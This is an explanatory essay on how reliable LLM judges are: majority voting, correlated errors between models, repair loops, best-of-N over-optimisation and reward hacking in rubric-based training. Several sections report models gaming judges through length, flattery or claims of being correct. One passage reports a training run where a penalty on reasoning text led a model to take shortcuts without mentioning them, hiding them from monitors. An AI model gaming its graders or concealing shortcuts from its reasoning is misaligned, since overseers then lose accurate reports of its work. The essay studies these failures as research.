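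In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and eventually almost certain to be right. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98% of the time.

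Shared errors can remove most of this benefit or reverse it. The table compares independent judges with two invented cases in which each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. In the first, every judge gets the same 15% of candidates wrong, and the judges err independently on about 6% of the rest. In the second, each judge is right 98% of the time on ordinary candidates but only 38% of the time on the 30% that are tricky.

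| Judges voting | Independent errors | 15% of candidates fool every judge | 30% of candidates are tricky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 85% | 77% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | 70% |

In the last column, most judges are wrong about a tricky candidate, so adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. The judges are better than chance on average, but the theorem requires them to be better than chance on each candidate.

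### When voting lowers the precision ceiling

A system that draws many candidates depends on its precision ceiling, and a single accuracy figure doesn't determine that. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, so voting helps only if it raises this ratio. Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false acceptance rates for one call, and tₖ and fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

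fₖ/f₁ > tₖ/t₁

Voting does harm when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. It can raise false acceptances without doing harm, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose 40% of answers are right. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass the judge on three calls out of four, and the rest pass on one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that passes most calls.

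Voting can lower or raise the ceiling, depending on how consistently the judge treats each right answer. If the judge always accepts nine-tenths of the right answers and always rejects the rest, voting leaves t, the share of right answers accepted, at 90%, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If every right answer has a 60% chance of passing each call, voting raises t from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

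Iyengar then tested the condition on recorded verdicts from eight LLM judges, treating each call as a verdict from a randomly chosen judge. The table shows the results of replacing one call with nine.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | From 50.7% to 53.4% (× 1.05) | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | From 93.1% to 95.5% (× 1.03) | × 1.07 |
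| Average ceiling per task | About 72% in both cases | From 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in success rate | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 candidates, +3.3 with 16, +4.8 with 64 |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. A single call might still have rejected one of these answers, but a majority vote of nine calls almost never did. Voting caught other wrong answers that only a few judges had accepted, but not enough to offset the ones it let through. On GPQA, the wrong answers that passed a single call had more often been accepted by only a minority of judges, so voting caught many of them.

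Even on GPQA, a forecast based on the judges' average error rates was too high. With 64 candidates, it predicted a gain of 10.0 points, about twice the real one. The averages left out how the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6 points.

Extra judge calls also use money that could pay for more candidates. When a judge call cost as much as generating an answer, always making nine calls scored 1.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.8 points lower on GPQA than the best split of the budget. Always making one call scored 0.1 and 2.6 points lower than that split, respectively.

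### Asking one judge several times

Calls to the same judge are even less independent. Yang and colleagues had judges vote repeatedly on the LLMBar comparisons, using a setting that makes a model's output vary from call to call. They estimated the correlation between the votes' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

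Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its votes had been independent, using five would have lowered accuracy to about 43%, because a single vote was right less than half the time. A model that gives each comparison its own probability of a correct verdict predicted accuracy better. When the correlation between votes is near 1, almost all of those probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so later votes repeat the first. Across the repeated-vote juries on LLMBar, this model's median error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when votes were assumed to be independent.

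Agreement among a generator's own answers is also weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments that drew 50 answers to each question. In 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often, but it was about as accurate. Both models are old, but agreement can mislead in the same way with any model that keeps repeating a mistake.

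### Judges from different companies

An obvious remedy is to use judges from different companies, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, a judge had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

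effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on two related datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an operator needs labelled examples to identify the best judge, and the nine judges averaged only 67.5% on the first dataset, so a panel can be a reasonable choice for an operator who can't compare the judges.

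All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. People may also disagree about the answers to some of the pairs the judges got wrong. But on RewardBench, where each comparison has a definite answer, the panel was still worth only 2.0 independent votes, and it scored 92.7% against 95.5% for the best judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence pairs raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

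Two judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated on average (about 0.44) than two from different companies (0.39). The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some systems require two checkers to agree before they accept an answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same wrong claim:

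f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)) × √(f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is the chance that both checkers accept a wrong claim if their errors are independent, and the second adds the effect of the correlation ρ. If each checker accepts 20% of wrong claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each checker accepts only 15% of wrong claims, both accept 6.8%.

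Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models, using probes that read each model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint false acceptances rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would therefore learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

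Some errors that two models share can be detected without labelled answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test alone could establish a lower bound of 2% to 11%. The test misses every case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

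One reason for shared errors is that different models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company developed each model. This also affects judges that check an answer by solving the problem themselves, because they accept any wrong answer that matches their own.

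In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

### When a mixed panel helps

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined votes on answers rather than on verdicts, using models from many companies. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems tested, so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Chen points out that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions and no two models' errors are correlated. All three fail together on a quarter of the questions if the number of wrong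 models is always odd, but never if it is always even.

Mixing models of unequal quality usually made results worse. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On the harder of two benchmarks, the vote was 10 points worse on average, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

Mixed panels did better when Chen matched the models for accuracy. Combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. A mixed panel is therefore worth trying when its members are about equally accurate and a labelled sample shows that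 they fail on different tasks.

Debate between judges may only reproduce the stronger judge's verdict. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate the LLMBar comparisons for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% together, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. The effect of debate is uncertain, however, because the software substituted a default verdict when it couldn't parse a judge's reply and didn't record how often this happened.

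### How a repair loop can lose right answers

A repair loop depends on the model that makes the repairs as well as on the checker. A simplified model of the loop uses four fixed rates. In each round, the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The system keeps the accepted answers and tries to repair the others. A repair makes a wrong answer right with probability r, and makes a right answer wrong with probability d. If a share Q of the answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

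Q − Q(1 − t)d + (1 − Q)(1 − f)r

The second term is the loss from right answers that the checker rejects and the repair damages. The third is the gain from wrong answers that the checker rejects and the repair fixes. Over many rounds, Q moves towards the point where the two are equal:

long-run share right = (1 − f)r / ((1 − f)r + (1 − t)d)

Suppose t = 0.8, f = 0.5, r = 0.1 and d = 0.5. If 70% of answers are right at the start, one round turns 7% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, leaving 64.5% right. The share of right answers is about 50% after five rounds and falls to 33% in the long run. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

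| Change to the rates | Right after one round, from 70% | Right in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 33% |
| f falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 65.9% | 49% |
| r rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 69.0% | 67% |
| t rises from 0.8 to 0.98 | 70.8% | 83% |
| d falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | 70.8% | 83% |

With independent candidates, false rejections mostly waste time. In a repair loop, they can also lead the model to change a right answer into a wrong one, so even a tenfold cut in false acceptances doesn't fix this loop. If t is 1, the loop never alters a right answer, so its results can only improve. When GPT-4 checked its own work at graph colouring, it rejected nearly all the right answers, which helps to explain why it did worse than without checking.

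The model rechecks every answer in each round, including those it has already accepted. Stopping at the first acceptance limits the damage, but with the original rates the loop would still submit a correct answer only 65.3% of the time.

The rates also change as the loop runs. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured a loop that worked well. Its chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because it had already fixed the easy mistakes. The formula is therefore a guide to whether a loop is likely to help or harm, but its long-run figure isn't a forecast.

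A loop can also find a correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, forced coding agents to keep revising their repairs to 30 HumanEval programs. After one revision, 82.0% of the current versions were correct. After two, 67.3% were, although 84.7% of the runs had produced a correct version at some point.

### Deciding when to stop

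Wu and colleagues developed VRR-Stop, which estimates before each repair whether it is likely to help. The system calls the judge eight times and uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes into b, the probability that the current answer is right. A repair has a chance (1 − b)r of fixing the answer and a chance bd of damaging it. VRR-Stop therefore repairs only while

b < r/(r + d)

The checker's error rates don't appear in this threshold, but the system needs them to calculate b.

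The main test used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to generate, judge and repair answers to 500 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark. To stress the loop, the researchers changed a number or condition in the repairing model's copy of the problem, while the judge still received the original. In one case, the first answer, $75, was correct, but the judge accepted it in only four of eight votes. Because its copy had "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", the repairing model changed the answer to $40, which the judge accepted in six of eight votes.

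In this setting, a repair fixed 32% of wrong answers and damaged 79% of right ones, so it is more likely to help than harm only when b, the estimated probability that the answer is right, is below 29%. About 70% of first answers were right, and each judge call accepted 82% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. At those rates, five acceptances out of eight raise b to 75%, so the system submits the answer, while four lower it to 27%, so the system attempts a repair. For a first answer, this rule is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

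| Method | Final answers right | Average repairs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until a majority of votes accepts | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Five repairs, whatever the votes | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 points, but that gap mostly measures the harm done by the corrupted problems, because the forced loop made every repair regardless of the judge's verdict. VRR-Stop beat majority voting by 3.2 points and making no repairs by 2.2 points, though the 2.2-point lead could have been chance. When the repairing model received the correct problem, five forced repairs raised the share of right answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, while VRR-Stop reached 84.5%.

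VRR-Stop usually has to estimate the judge's error rates without labelled verdicts. It looks for two groups of answers, treating those the judge accepts often as right and those it accepts rarely as wrong. It estimates r and d from up to 300 labelled repairs. The method also assumes that repeated votes are independent once the answer is fixed, which the high correlations in Yang and colleagues' experiment make doubtful. In the main test, VRR-Stop scored lower with the true rates (69.4%) than with its own estimates, so its assumptions don't fit the data exactly.

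The estimates failed badly with Llama-3-8B, which accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones when used as the judge. VRR-Stop estimated that the judge rejected 7.7% of right answers, but it actually rejected 60.9%. VRR-Stop therefore treated a rejection as strong evidence of a mistake and sent many right answers for repair, which damaged 94% of the right answers it received. Only 22.3% of the final answers were right, compared with 80.3% without repair. The estimate was further from the truth with 300 calibration examples than with 120.

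For judges this weak, Wu and colleagues propose a simpler rule called VRR-Guard. It keeps the current best answer unless a repaired version receives at least five more of the eight votes. With Llama-3-8B, this brought the share of right answers back to 79.3%. The same caution lowers accuracy when repairs work well. With the correct problem and Qwen2.5-3B, VRR-Guard reached 81.0%, 6.5 points below five forced repairs.

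## Searching or training against a judge's score

A judge's error rates are measured on a particular set of answers and may not hold for others. When a system samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, or trains the generator to earn higher scores, it favours answers the judge overrates as well as good ones. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can therefore fail on the answers this produces. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation, or reward hacking when a model learns to exploit the judge during training.

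### Small errors and rare large ones

Two invented judges show how much the type of error matters. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first judge adds normally distributed noise of the same size to every answer's quality, so its errors have thin tails, meaning that very large errors almost never occur. The second judge scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by at least 10 points, whatever its quality. Half of those errors exceed 20 points and a tenth exceed 100, so its errors have a heavy tail.

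The first judge ranks two random answers correctly 75% of the time, and the second does so 99.9% of the time. The table shows the average true quality of the highest-scoring answer.

| Candidates drawn | Perfect judge | Small errors on every answer | Rare, very large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

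With the first judge, half of the winning score is error on average. Among 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 but has a true quality of 2.7. More search still finds better answers, even though the score overstates how good they are.

The second judge is better for up to a few hundred candidates and then becomes useless. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten are overrated, and the winner is nearly always the one with the largest error, so its quality is that of an answer picked at random. This result depends on the heavy tail. If every large error added exactly 10 points, the overrated candidates would differ only in quality, and the winner's quality would average about 1.5.

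A test on 1,000 random answers would have a 37% chance of finding no errors by the second judge. Overall tests can miss weaknesses in real judges in a similar way. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that passed the overall tests on 485 comparisons. On the 154 that concerned following precise instructions, it chose the labelled answer only 58 times when given a strict prompt, with ties counted as misses. The judge would be much less helpful than its overall result suggests in a search that produced mostly answers of that kind.

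### The curve that rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then searched or trained against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

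They measured the amount of optimisation with the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's original one. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the average gold score followed the curve

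R = d(α − βd)

The constant α describes how quickly the score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement is lost. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain is 0.83 with 10 candidates and peaks at 1.00 with about 147. It then falls to 0.66 with 60,000 candidates and reaches zero only at about 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows roughly as the square root of log N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000.

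Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β log d). The gold score rose and then fell at larger KL divergences than with best-of-N, but reinforcement learning can also move much further from the original generator. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Adding a penalty on divergence did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping training early.

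Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely learned anything. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise noticeably more.

Normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score fell. If true quality and noise are independent and normal, then

expected quality above average = score above average × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

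This always rises with the score, as it did for the first invented judge. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

Training can over-optimise even without a separate reward model, when a method adjusts the generator directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same logarithmic curve fitted the results of such methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

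The original experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold and proxy scores came from related models that may share errors, so it couldn't measure how far the gold model departed from human judgment. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

### Using the score more cautiously

The decline can be avoided. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N, however many candidates there are. Even then, the gains slow down as candidates are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true quality is normally distributed, no method of selecting from N candidates can raise it by more than √(2 log N) standard deviations on average. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates with a perfect judge then adds only about 1.3 standard deviations,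 so stopping early often gives up little.

The same paper studies pessimistic selection, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3, and another scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Best-of-N picks the first, but a rule that subtracts the full uncertainty picks the second, by 0.7 to 0.6. This works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the judge is wrong.

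Ordinary best-of-N submits the highest-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-N picks one at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance, and a setting controls how strongly the score counts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tuned this setting, and the number of candidates in ordinary best-of-N, to limit over-optimisation. In one result, the best tuned method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates, although the proxy and true rewards disagreed only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses.

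Finding the best setting, however, requires some measure of true reward. If the operator tunes the rule with the same judge that supplies the scores, the best setting will appear to be no caution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes theoretical work that relates the loss to the number of samples, the reward model's accuracy and the original generator. An operator therefore can't determine a safe number of candidates from the judge's accuracy alone.

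Some systems use the judge's score while they are still writing an answer. A beam search, for example, keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions and extends them, so an early mistake by the judge can remove every correct partial solution. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cite evidence that widening such a search can reduce accuracy when the scores are noisy.

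Their alternative samples each reasoning step with a probability that depends on both the generator and the score. For complete solutions, the target is

chance of selection ∝ generator's probability × (judge's score)^α

In this formula, α controls how strongly the judge's score affects which solution the system selects. Suppose the generator writes solution A 90% of the time and solution B 10%, and the judge scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With α = 1, the system selects A about 83% of the time. With α = 20, it almost always selects B. If the scores are accurate probabilities of being correct, then with α = 1 the system selects solutions in the same proportions as they occur among the generator's correct solutions.

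The full method also predicts whether a partial solution is likely to lead to a right answer, because a step can be correct without making progress. It then takes a majority vote across several completed solutions. Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than ordinary voting and beam search on five reasoning benchmarks, using small generators with up to 4 billion parameters.

### When the judge supplies the training reward

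Training can exploit a judge's errors more than selecting among a fixed set of answers does. In a common method called GRPO, the generator writes several answers to each prompt and a judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Because this process repeats with the updated generator, answers that exploit the judge's errors can become common even if they were rare at first.

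*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term in the judge's score instead of true quality. Random noise tends to average out over many training examples, but the generator can learn to exploit a consistent preference for long answers, flattery or claims of correctness.

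Many recent experiments use a rubric, a list of requirements that the judge marks as met or unmet. The reward is usually the weighted share of requirements met. Rubrics allow training on medical advice or scientific explanations, where no program can check the whole answer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge's strength matters by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, not used in training, assessed the results.

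On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of requirements. In 10.3% of all its verdicts, it credited a requirement that the majority considered unmet. During training, it began to credit requirements it had not credited before. The three panel judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. For science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

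The 10.3% and 65% figures have different denominators, but the rise from 39% to 65% is a direct comparison. A test of the judge before training would therefore have missed much of the problem. The stronger judge did far better. The panel unanimously rejected 15–21% of its new credits in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. So training against the weak judge helped at first, and most of the damage came from continuing too long.

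The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in almost the same proportions.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a clearer decline. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, every 20 steps, graded answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. For the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

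Claude's scores aren't ground truth either. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias toward strictness or generosity would shift all of Claude's scores equally, and wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. A bias that changed as the answers changed could still do so. The comparison with people in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues is more direct but still partial. The panel's judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

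Training can also make the judge's score uninformative. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined a model after 600 steps of training with rubrics. In 41.2% of the groups of eight answers, every answer received full marks, so only other parts of the reward, such as length penalties, could separate them.

Some of the high scores came from answers in which the model claimed to be correct. When another judge, told to ignore such claims, regraded the flagged answers, the average score fell. A model with full marks could therefore still have room to improve.

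*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model with perfect rankings can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. A judge that scores good answers only slightly above bad ones ranks them correctly, but the generator may learn very slowly from its scores.

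### A penalty on written reasoning

The same problem can affect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers check this text for shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without doing the task. If training penalises what the text says, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the language associated with them, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

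If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 per 100 initial shortcuts. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

Google compared this with a similar run that calculated the penalty without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the drop. But this is only one small run, and the method for detecting shortcuts in solutions may make errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

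Citing Google's figures, Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models have more control over their reasoning text than OpenAI's models do. This control would probably make it easier for a model to satisfy a penalty on its reasoning without changing its behaviour, although the Google experiment didn't test this.

### Retraining the judge, holding one back and running code

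Developers can retrain the judge on the generator's latest answers, keep a separate judge for evaluation, or add checks that run code. The evidence supports each measure, but none removes the problem.

Retraining addresses the main cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues found, because it teaches the judge about answers that used to be unfamiliar. Their curve implies that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by

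βd log k

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd, which is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It assumes α and β stay the same in every round and applies only up to some maximum number of rounds. Retraining also requires reliable new labels. If the labels come from a judge the generator has already learned to exploit, the new reward model may learn the same mistakes.

Rubric dropout changes the target using fewer resources. In each training step, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the requirements from the reward and scored every answer to a prompt on the same remaining ones. An exploit that satisfies only one requirement then earns nothing in steps that drop that requirement. Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so they also tried dropping similar ones together. If two copies each have a 50% chance of removal, both disappear 25% of the time when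 dropped independently and 50% of the time when dropped together.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half of the requirements raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions. This reduced the decline but didn't stop it, and the best scores during training were almost the same whether or not requirements were dropped.

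Holding back a judge and stopping at the right time helped more than dropout in this experiment. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5% on science questions, about ten points above the later average with dropout. That peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so luck probably raised it a little but is unlikely to account for the ten-point gap.

Frequent evaluation with several strong judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a signal that needs no judge. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together as the model learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. This measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four main training runs, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's.

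A held-out judge can miss errors that it shares with the training judge. This is a serious concern because the weak and strong judges made similar mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it, so their figures leave out any error that even one panel judge shared with the training judge. Like a held-out test, a held-out judge also loses its value if developers repeatedly use it to make choices during training.

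Sounding convincing doesn't help an answer pass an executable check, so these checks can block many exploits that work on a judge. In the earlier example, suppose a program rejected nine in ten of the answers that the second judge badly overrated. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's average quality would rise from 1.2 to 2.9. With 10,000, it would be about 1.4, and with still more it would again approach zero. Unless the program catches every overrated answer, quality still collapses, but only after ten times as many candidates. Programs can also have loopholes, as AlphaEvolve's users found. For medical advice, a program can check a dose calculation more easily than whether the treatment suits the patient.

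Even an accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare the original model with the one trained using the stronger judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete and more likely to contain the rubric's items, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The new answers also tended to be longer and contain more claims. The evidence linking these changes to the lower overall ratings is only correlational, but a rubric that mostly rewards the presence of information clearly favors longer answers.

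## Judging work that has no agreed right answer

Measuring a checker's error rates requires a ground truth, and for some work competent people don't agree on one. Two experienced editors can disagree about which of two essays is better, and two scientists can disagree about which project deserves funding, without either being mistaken. For such work, the reliability of an LLM judge depends on whose opinion, or which later event, it is supposed to match.

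### Majority, expert, client or outcome

The most common standard is a group's majority answer. Kohli's test of nine judges labeled each pair of sentences with the most common answer among 100 people. If 55 people chose one answer and 45 chose another, a judge that agreed with the 45 was marked wrong.

A named expert gives more consistent labels, but those labels include the expert's personal tastes. The client's opinion matters commercially, but clients change their minds. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

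Pleasing a client also differs from pleasing an LLM judge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also says it seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. These are one user's impressions.

Work can also be judged by later outcomes, which can seem more objective. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the research literature up to 2025 and scored more than 90,000 of their proposals by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the papers they cited and in the ideas they proposed. But this standard rewards predicting what a field will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought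 of would score badly. Most rejected ideas also have no outcome to judge, because nobody carries them out.

Once a developer chooses a standard, such as one client's approval, the earlier formulas apply with that standard in place of ground truth. The precision ceiling could be different for another client, even with the same judge and candidates.

### How disagreement limits an agreement score

Suppose a judge has to choose the better of two candidates, and a share m of experts prefer the more popular one. Two experts picked at random agree with probability

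m² + (1 − m)²

No judge can agree with a randomly chosen expert more often than one that always picks the candidate most experts prefer. If, in each pair, 70% of experts prefer the same candidate, that judge agrees with a random expert 70% of the time, while two random experts agree with each other 58% of the time.

A judge can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. If two random experts agree on 77% of pairs, the best possible score is between 77% and 87%. It is 77% if the experts are unanimous on 54% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 87% if, in every pair, about 87% of them prefer the same candidate. A judge that scores 80% could therefore be close to the best possible score or have room to improve. It could also score higher than the average expert just by predicting the majority preference.

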